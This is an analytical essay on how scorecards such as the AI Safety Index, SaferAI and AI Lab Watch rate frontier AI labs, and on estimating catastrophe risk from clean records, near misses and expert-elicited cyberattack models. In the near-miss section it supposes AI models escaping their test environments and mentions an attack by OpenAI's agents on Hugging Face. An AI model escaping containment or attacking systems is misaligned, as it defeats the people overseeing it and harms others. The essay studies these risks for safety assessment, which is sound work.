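It seems natural for a preparedness rating to grade a lab's observed practice against its commitments. The two best-documented scorecards differ somewhat from this approach. The AI Safety Index combines commitments, practice and openness in one grade, while SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only commitments.

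### How the AI Safety Index works

The July 2026 Index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The Institute's staff chose 37 indicators, each covering one aspect of a company's policies or conduct, and sorted them into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers before release |
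| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmark scores, user privacy, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the framework identifies and treats risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of the model's standing instructions, incident reporting |

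The staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They then passed the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter per domain.

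The reviewers worked from written standards, so in principle all nine companies could earn an A. For current harms, a C means occasional moderate failures, reasonable robustness and serious harms that are mostly under control. But the reviewers had no rule for how much each indicator should count within a domain. One reviewer might care most about outside testing and another about human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do harm, so they could give different grades for risk assessment based on the same evidence.

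Free weighting lets an expert mark a company down heavily for one serious gap. Under a fixed formula, the company might make up those points on minor items. The Institute acknowledges that free weighting causes some inconsistency between reviewers. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between Bs and Ds. Reviewers did differ on governance at the weaker companies. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported.

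The Institute converts the reviewers' grades to points, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the points within each domain, then averages the six domains, so each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however much it has to do with catastrophe. Existential safety has the same weight as information sharing, where one of the ten indicators is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. The current harms domain includes watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated content but would do little to stop a biological attack. The overall grade therefore measures responsible conduct in general, which is broader than preparedness.

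### Averaging against a weakest-link rule

Anthropic had the highest overall grade in July 2026, a C+. Its domain grades show how the average works.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Points for the July grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | C+ | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B- | B | 3.0 |
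| Information sharing | A- | B+ | 3.3 |

The points add up to 15.3, and dividing by six gives 2.55. The published score is 2.66, presumably because the Institute averages exact domain scores that are a little higher than the points assigned to the letter grades. Both scores are a C+, since B- starts at 2.7.

Existential safety has little influence on the overall grade. If the reviewers had given Anthropic zero points for it, the company's overall score would have fallen to about 2.4, still a C+. A reader who sees only the overall grade cannot tell whether a company has a weak plan for controlling very advanced AI or no plan at all.

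Averaging also hides changes over time. Four of Anthropic's six domain grades rose between the two editions and the other two fell, yet its overall score moved only from 2.67 to 2.66. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. The Institute added two indicators between the editions and a new reviewer joined the panel, so a drop that small may have nothing to do with OpenAI's conduct.

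An average suits a case where strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. That is often untrue of safety, because publishing a model's instructions does nothing to contain a model that its developer can't control. A rater could instead name one or more domains as critical and cap the total at the lowest of them:

overall grade = the lower of (average grade, lowest critical grade)

The next table applies this rule to the Index's published grades, first with existential safety as the critical domain and then with risk assessment.

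| Company | Published average | Published grade | Capped at existential safety | Capped at risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

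If a company's overall grade can't exceed its existential safety grade, no company gets more than a D+ and six of the nine fail. This rule discards a lot of information. Meta has published a framework that one reviewer praised for strong threat modelling, and Mistral has none, but both would receive an F. Neither could raise its grade without improving on existential safety, so the rule gives them less reason to fix anything else.

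A cap also makes the total depend on a single domain, so if the reviewers misjudge existential safety, the other five domains no longer dilute the error. Experts agree less about what makes a plan for controlling superhuman AI credible than about what makes a whistleblowing policy good. The choice of critical domain matters just as much. Capping at the risk assessment grade instead changes only two grades, those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

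Even so, a cap is the better rule for a grade that readers will take as a verdict on preparedness for catastrophe. A false C+ could persuade a regulator or customer that a lab has the essentials in place, while an overly harsh D+ would mostly embarrass the lab. Publishing the domain grades next to the capped total would restore most of the information the cap removes. The rater should choose the critical domains before seeing any company's results, because a later choice could be used to favour one company.

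### How SaferAI scores safety frameworks

A SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues uses fixed weights. It assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. On each criterion, a company receives 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Zero means the framework does not mention the subject, and 25% means it covers the subject partly and with few details. A promise that the company "will" do something receives a higher score than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

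The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), an Index scoring sheet with the same structure, shows how the weights combine. Anthropic scored 50% for covering the risks known from the literature and 10% for justifying the ones it left out. The two criteria count equally, so its score for known risks was 30%. That score makes up 40% of the risk identification score, which makes up a quarter of the total. A perfect score for justifying the exclusions would have added 4.5 points to Anthropic's total (90 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25).

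In the study, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a lab would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve labs had adopted on each criterion.

This figure helps a rater separate measures that a lab has chosen not to adopt from those that nobody has worked out. The gap is largest in governance, where the median score is 20% and the best-of-all-peers score is 75%. Only Anthropic describes a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven companies score zero on internal audit. Other industries have had both for decades, so a lab without them has little excuse. In risk analysis and evaluation, even the best-of-all-peers score is only 39%, and no company scores above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk it has not already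 listed. A low score in this area may reflect the state of the science as much as the lab's attitude.

Scoring against fixed criteria still required judgement. The line between a score of 25% and one of 50% is blurry, and the researchers expect reasonable people to disagree about it. One of two researchers scored each criterion first, and two others checked the results for consistency. Unlike the Institute, the researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company or critic can challenge any of them.

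The more serious limitation is that the criteria test whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A lab that sets its danger threshold too high to catch a dangerous model can score as well as a lab with a sensible threshold. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a technology firm that came third in the study with 24%. The study discloses this, but it still puts SaferAI in an awkward position as a rater.

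SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The study's scores are older. Its score for Anthropic, for instance, applies to a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

### Why raters disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta

A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. It covers only extreme risks and mostly grades what companies have done. It gives 27% of the weight to risk assessment and 21% to preventing scheming, in which an AI system fakes good behaviour to gain power. The rest goes to safety research, misuse, security, information sharing and planning.

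The raters differ most sharply over two companies.

| Scorecard | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's study | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 21% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026, safety frameworks only | C | C- |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026, overall | C | D+ |

The percentages can't be compared across rows, but the order and the gaps are informative. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework has more specific threat scenarios and more detailed plans for monitoring a model after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

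The weights in AI Lab Watch support this explanation. DeepMind and Meta are roughly 16 points apart there. Risk assessment, on which DeepMind scored 29% and Meta 1%, accounts for 7.6 of those points, and safety research accounts for another 3.9. SaferAI's study gives no credit for research a company has published or tests it has already run. In the AI Safety Index, the two companies are also close on frameworks and further apart overall, although both had revised their frameworks by then.

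SaferAI's ratings changed when it narrowed the range of evidence it used. Its first round, in October 2024, drew on everything the companies had published, and Google DeepMind came second. The July 2025 round, covered in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), used only their frameworks, and Google DeepMind came fourth, behind Meta. Some companies had published new frameworks between the two rounds, so the narrower evidence may not explain the whole drop.

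The raters could all be right about Meta, since a company can write a specific framework and still do little testing. But someone who needs to know how Meta will handle its next model should give more weight to the scorecards that measure conduct.

All three raters put Anthropic first, but their ratings are not fully independent because the Index relies partly on the other two. Its safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence SaferAI supplied, though the Index's own reviewers do the grading. For existential safety, it uses AI Lab Watch's record of the companies' safety research. If SaferAI has left out an important criterion or AI Lab Watch has overlooked a body of research, the Index may repeat the mistake.

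The problem resembles default correlation in a CDO. If the errors of n equally accurate raters have an average correlation of r, averaging their scores reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent raters would:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three raters with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.5 independent raters. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real correlation. Even so, a new scorecard that collected its own evidence would probably add more than another panel reading the same files.

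### The case for publishing scores anyway

The raters acknowledge limits to their scores. The Institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Labs seldom disclose how well they protect their models from theft, so the Institute does not grade this, even though theft could give a dangerous model to people who would remove its safeguards. AI Lab Watch did grade preparation for extreme security threats, and no company scored above 5%. The Institute also warns that hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture may count for too little.

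Stein-Perlman is the most openly doubtful about the numbers. According to the site, he endorses "the words more than the numbers". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted that he didn't feel great about the numbers, and one reader asked why the site had so many. He replied that they conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

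A weighted total is hard to interpret. A score of 37% means only that the lab earned 37% of the points on one rater's list of criteria, using that rater's weights. It doesn't mean that the lab has removed 37% of the risk or is 37% of the way to being safe. A score on a single criterion is easier to defend, because the rater can point to a missing audit or a vague threshold.

The strongest argument for publishing is that these specific findings can be useful even if the totals are poor measures of risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one lab commits to a measure, others find it harder to call that measure impractical. A lab that wants to improve can see which provision to copy and from whom. Regulators can see which gaps are common across the industry and might need a law. The Future of Life Institute also hopes that visible comparisons will create reputational pressure that counteracts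 the commercial pressure to cut corners.

Reputational pressure may also encourage labs to write impressive promises that they don't intend to keep, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. This danger is greatest when a rater grades only documents. Checking a sample of promises against what labs actually do would reduce it, and even outsiders can do some of that checking. For example, anyone could see that xAI had released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised.

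## Working out what a record without catastrophes shows

No frontier lab has caused a catastrophe so far. A rater who grades labs on their conduct has to decide how much credit to give them for that record.

### The rule of three

Suppose every lab has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that outcomes are independent across labs and years. A lab-year is one lab operating for one year. The chance of no catastrophe in n lab-years is then (1 − p)^n.

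If p were large, a long clean record would be very lucky. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound, which solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

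Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming complication rates of zero. They gave the rule for series of more than 30 patients because the approximation is less accurate for smaller ones.

Ten labs operating for three years make 30 lab-years, so the upper bound is about 10% per lab-year (9.5% without the approximation). If all ten labs ran that much risk, at least one catastrophe would occur in 63% of years, and three years in a row without one would still happen one time in twenty. Supporting a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 lab-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years for ten labs.

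The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. We would also expect thirty lab-years without a catastrophe if the true risk were one in a million. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make these effects seem more common than they are.

### Why thirty lab-years are worth less than thirty trials

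The 10% figure is still too low, because lab-years are neither independent nor alike. Labs use similar training methods and safeguards, so a technique that defeats one lab's safeguards may defeat those of several. In the extreme case, where all ten labs would fail in the same year or none would, three years amount to three trials, and the upper bound rises to 63% per lab-year.

The models also become more capable every year. If only the most recent year's models could have caused a catastrophe, the first 20 lab-years are no evidence, and the remaining ten give a bound of 26%. If the risk instead doubled each year, the same clean record would be consistent with a risk per lab as high as 4% in the first year, 8% in the second and 16% in the third, which implies 32% in the fourth. The doubling is only an illustration. Better safeguards may have reduced the risk over the same period, and a record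 with no failures can't show whether they outweighed the growth in capability.

Pooling the labs' records also hides differences between them. A year without a catastrophe at a company with a weak model is poor evidence about a company with the strongest one.

### How banks estimate defaults they have not seen

Banks have a similar problem with loans to governments and other banks, which rarely default. International banking rules require lenders to estimate a default probability anyway, with a larger margin of caution where the data is poor. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposes a method that needs only the number of borrowers in each grade and a ranking of the grades.

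In Pluto and Tasche's example, a bank has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C, and none defaulted during the year. Using grade A's data alone, the upper bound on an A borrower's probability of default would be almost 3%. But if the ranking is correct, A borrowers are at worst as risky as those in B and C, so the bank can calculate the bound for A as if all 800 borrowers were equally risky. For B it pools B and C, and for C it uses only C's data. Pluto and Tasche call this "most prudent estimation".

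| Grade | Borrowers in the calculation | 95% bound, independent defaults | 95% bound, correlated defaults | Correlated, five clean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.37% | 1.31% | 0.16% |
| B | 700 | 0.43% | 1.45% | 0.18% |
| C | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% | 0.37% |

The correlated columns use a model much like the agencies' CDO simulations, in which one common factor, such as the state of the economy, affects every borrower. A modest correlation of 12% between the values of borrowers' assets roughly triples the bounds, because a clean year may only mean the year was good for everyone. Five clean years lower the bounds sharply, since the economy has had five chances to turn bad.

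The method gives the bank an estimate of default probability that is above zero and that it can defend from its own records. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, reports that practitioners seem to use the method widely despite criticism that it is too conservative. He also quotes a UK rule that required banks to use an upper bound.

The caution makes the bank's estimates less accurate, and it costs the bank money because the estimates help determine how much capital it must hold. Suppose three of the 800 borrowers default, two from B and one from C. The overall default rate is 0.375%, but the 95% bound for A is 0.97%, even though nobody in A defaulted. Pluto and Tasche suggest scaling the estimates down, but scaling them to match the observed rate removes all the caution.

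The size of the margin also depends on the confidence level, which the data don't determine. In Tasche's example of one default among 1,000 borrowers, the bound is 0.47% at 95% confidence, 0.27% at 75% and 0.17% at 50%. Banks and their supervisors often argue about which level to use. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate levels and expect the choice to involve expert judgement.

A rater could apply the method to labs, but the result would be easy to misread. With three labs in grade A, four in B and three in C, three years without a catastrophe give bounds of 9.5%, 13% and 28%, if the labs are independent. The method assumes that the ranking is correct, so these bounds depend only on how many labs are in each grade. They are not evidence that A labs are about three times as safe as C labs, because they would be the same if the rater had assigned the grades at random.

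### Why testing cannot show that software is extremely reliable

A rater who can't wait for more lab-years might hope to get the missing trials from testing. Engineers who certify safety-critical software have already studied this approach. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

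Engineers can overload a bridge in a test and infer that it will survive normal traffic. Software has no equivalent measure of stress, because it fails when particular combinations of events trigger design mistakes. Testers therefore mostly have to run it and wait to see whether it fails.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out what the waiting proves with a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior (a belief held before seeing the data) and updates it. For an observer who begins in what they call complete ignorance, and then sees no failure in t₀ hours:

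chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a thousand clean hours give only even odds of another thousand. To get even odds of a billion clean hours, testers would have to run the software for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. By the same formula, three clean years for the AI industry as a whole give even odds of three more and a 9% chance of thirty more.

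Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In test data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers tend to find frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence has to be rebuilt through further running without failures, and replacing one AI model with the next is a much bigger change than a fix.

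A developer's good record with earlier products is also weak evidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no knowledge of its success rate should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten safe releases in a row, the chance that the eleventh is safe would be 92%, but only if it is the same kind of product.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject and denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. Cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment, and the means of deciding what counts as a failure, could be trusted. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) examined another approach, which is to argue that a program may have no faults at all. This does not look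 promising for AI models, since testers keep finding ways to make them misbehave.

A small number of tests can support a modest claim about an AI system. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 test runs without a failure are enough to show, at 90% confidence, that an AI control policy fails less than 5% of the time. It is much harder to show that a harm is very rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that passes all 520 harmful prompts in a benchmark. A rater who initially thought the model's harm rate was equally likely to be 1% or 0.5% should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%.

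Besides using more prompts, testers can use more informative ones. Kaur shows that a test's value depends on how differently safe and unsafe models respond to it. If an attack succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. Those two percentages are hard to know because measuring them requires some models that the testers already know to be safe or unsafe.

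The probability of failures of a kind nobody has yet seen is even harder to estimate. According to *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), the only upper bound anyone can set on it before testing, without further assumptions, is 100%. The paper's method uses test results to reduce that bound, but in its simplest form it requires testers to draw inputs at random from a fixed distribution, which isn't how attackers choose theirs.

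Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. Under UK nuclear guidelines of the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the evidence, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reduction in risk. A rater could likewise limit how much a clean record can raise a grade.

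### How the answer depends on the prior

The even-odds result assumes an observer with no prior knowledge. A better-informed observer can reach a very different answer from the same data, and that answer depends mostly on the observer's prior beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini found that if engineers need even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand, they essentially have to start out believing that the system meets that target.

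*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example. Doctors inject a new contrast agent into 167 patients before X-rays and see no serious reactions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But suppose the old agent harmed 0.15% of patients, and before the trial the doctors were 95% sure the new one would harm fewer than 0.75%. After the trial, they can be 95% sure the risk is below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the first bound.

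Statisticians use several "noninformative" priors, which they regard as neutral, to represent having no prior knowledge. Winkler and colleagues found that these priors give very different answers when the data contain no events, so using one doesn't solve the problem.

A rater can use a simple calculation to update a prior for a lab's annual risk of catastrophe. If the prior's average is 1/k, the rater treats it as one catastrophe already seen in k lab-years. After 30 more lab-years without a catastrophe, the average falls to 1/(k + 30).

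| Average risk per lab-year before seeing the record | After 30 clean lab-years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.77% |
| 0.1% | 0.097% |

The record nearly eliminates the disagreement between the two most pessimistic raters. The other two began a factor of ten apart and are still a factor of eight apart, so raters in that range have to base most of their answer on other sources, such as risk scenarios or expert estimates.

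Choosing the most cautious figure is not always safe either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 0.023% for the test's false-positive rate, which implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using an average rate informed by medical experts, the chance was 5.3%, so the "conservative" figure had understated the danger by a factor of almost three. Winkler and colleagues recommend using everything known and reporting the full range of uncertainty, which they call being candid. A rater of labs could follow that advice by publishing the prior next to the result.

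### When near misses add information

Labs have had many smaller incidents, and some were early steps toward a possible catastrophe. Engineers call these precursors. An event tree, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, starts from a precursor and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether that safeguard works.

Suppose that AI models escape their test environments 20 times in three years, and that a second safeguard stops every escape. By the rule of three, the second safeguard fails at most 15% of the time (3/20). At 6.7 escapes a year, the upper bound is one catastrophe a year. Applying the rule directly to the three years without a catastrophe gives the same bound (3/3), because the number of near misses, 20, cancels out of the first calculation.

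The escapes are more useful if the rater has separate evidence about the second safeguard. If that safeguard stopped all of 3,000 staged escapes, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%, and the bound falls to about 0.7% a year. This assumes that staged escapes resemble real ones and that whatever defeats the first safeguard doesn't also weaken the second. Such evidence is scarce, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, because little is known about how well controls on frontier AI work. Near misses can also correct a mistaken assumption. A lab that had expected one escape a decade would have to abandon that figure after 20 in three years.

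Tests in which an AI agent fails every separate step of a dangerous task are partial data of the same sort. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four steps. Testers start an agent at each step ten times, and it always fails. If a failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, these 40 results support a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support the same claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at any step in real use than it was in the test.

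People tend to draw the wrong lesson from near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers count them as successes and so feel safer. Later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then take bigger risks. According to AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, people cut back on precautions after an account of a near miss that stresses good prevention, but not after one that stresses luck.

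A rater therefore needs to find out what stopped each incident. If a safeguard worked as designed, the rater can count one success for it, but by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, one success in one trial still leaves a one-in-three chance of failure next time. If luck stopped the incident, the rater should give the safeguards no credit. In both cases, the incident is evidence that the earlier defences can fail. It would therefore be a mistake to count the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as a clean result, even though it was not a catastrophe.

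Comparing labs by their number of near misses is risky, because a lab that monitors its models closely will find more. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, of any drug trial that reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. A rater can ask a lab how it detects incidents and how many model runs it monitored, and should give little credit for a count of zero if the lab can't answer.

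## Estimating risk from scenarios and expert judgement

When there are no past catastrophes to learn from, a risk estimate depends mostly on the rater's prior beliefs. Engineers in other industries improve on this by splitting a possible disaster into steps and estimating each one. There is no data on AI-enabled catastrophes, but there is a little on some of the steps, such as how often cyberattack victims pay a ransom, and experts can judge the rest.

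In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that scenarios and estimates should be used together. People who estimate without scenarios tend to measure whatever is easy to measure, and scenarios alone don't show which precaution would reduce the risk most.

### How SaferAI builds a risk model

In December 2025 SaferAI, the non-profit that also scores labs' safety frameworks, published a way of doing this with numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each of the nine models uses the same formula:

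expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

The modellers started with about 560 possible scenarios, one for each combination of attacker type, target type and attack method. They dropped the unrealistic ones, the near-duplicates and those where AI would make little difference. That left nine, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to states stealing secrets. They also favoured attacks that were already common, so the models mostly leave out new kinds of attack that AI might make possible.

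The modellers then break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking tactics, and leave out any step that an attacker could fail without losing the whole attack. For every input they first estimate a baseline, which is its value if AI gave attackers no real help. The baselines come from crime statistics, police reports and security companies where these have figures, and otherwise from the modellers' own judgement. An outside expert reviews each model. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one test of one expert.

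Finally, they estimate how much AI changes each input and combine the results by simulation.

### A worked example: ransomware

The most fully documented model covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. In the scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in an internet-facing program, steals the company's files, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

The modellers also derive the number of gangs from a series of estimates. They start from about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations. They assume that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of the remaining gangs both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs still left break in by this route. That leaves about ten gangs.

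The table gives the baseline inputs. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the modellers think there is a 90% chance that each true value lies between them.

| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of breaking in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
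| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Chance of collecting valuable files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Chance of copying the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Chance of encrypting the systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
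| Victim's recovery cost | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, so the chance of a successful attack is the product of all nine, or 6.4%. The two costs add up to about $0.8 million. The baseline is therefore:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The modellers use Monte Carlo simulation to put a range around this figure. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. All the values in one draw come from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about one step stays pessimistic about the rest. Multiplying all the low values together gives about $29,000 a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives about $16 billion, but neither is a sensible bound because the modellers are unlikely to have erred in the same direction on every input.

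The simulation estimates annual damage from attackers using the best AI of October 2025 at between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, with a peak near $103 million. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom. If attackers had an AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks the modellers used, the range would be $30 million to $2.9 billion.

When Murray and colleagues compare averages, AI raises the expected damage in this scenario, even though the $103 million peak is close to the $102 million baseline. Those two figures can't be compared directly, because the baseline is a product of most likely values, while the peak comes from a lopsided distribution whose average is well above it.

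Because the inputs are public, anyone can check them against each other, which would be impossible if the modellers had just called the risk "moderate". One of the three methods behind the figure of 200 attempts starts from records suggesting that each gang member carries out three or four successful attacks a year, or about 35 for a gang of ten. Yet 200 attempts with a 6.4% success rate would produce only about 13 successful attacks. The same method assumes a success rate of about 10%, and using 6.4% instead would raise its estimate from 350 attempts to about 550, which is above the top of the modellers' range for this input.

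The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past a lab's safeguards, but leave it out because determined attackers can currently get past most of them. This factor is the most important one for a preparedness rating, because without it the result measures how dangerous a capable AI would be in criminal hands, not how well any lab is prepared. If unrestricted use of a lab's model added $100 million a year to the damage, safeguards that kept three quarters of attackers from using it would reduce that to $25 million.

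### Expert rounds and benchmark scores

No data links an AI model's test scores to the damage criminals do with it, so SaferAI asked experts to estimate the relationship. It used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see and discuss one another's reasons, and then estimate again. Working alone first keeps a senior or talkative member from deciding everyone's answer.

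Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part. For each input, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems for AI models). The team asked them, in rough terms, how likely a gang would be to succeed at this step if it used an AI that could reliably solve the given task and nothing harder. Experts gave their lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then stated how confident they were that the truth lay within their range. Between the two rounds, they met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events).

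The main advantage of this design is that raters can keep using it as labs release new models. They can run the benchmark on each new model and look up the corresponding risk without reconvening the panel. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had earlier piloted the idea with one benchmark and one input in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

The link is less reliable when the test doesn't closely match the crime. Of the two benchmarks, Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither tests negotiation, so the experts had to estimate how well an AI could extract a ransom based on how well it solved Cybench's puzzles, some of which involve cryptography. A benchmark also stops being useful once the leading models solve everything in it, because the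 rater can no longer use it to tell which of them is more dangerous.

The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

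To estimate only ten inputs, each expert had to provide 50 sets of numbers with reasons, which took weeks or months of part-time work. Researchers tend to ask larger panels broader questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. Such a survey can help a rater choose which risks to model, but it doesn't show which step of a scenario the experts disagree about.

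### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI had the resources for a human panel on only one of its nine risk models, the ransomware model described above. For the other eight, it instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) makes the general case for this approach. Language models are trained on a vast amount of technical literature and threat reports, and they may be able to turn that material into useful probabilities. They are also cheap enough to produce thousands of estimates, and a critic can rerun the process.

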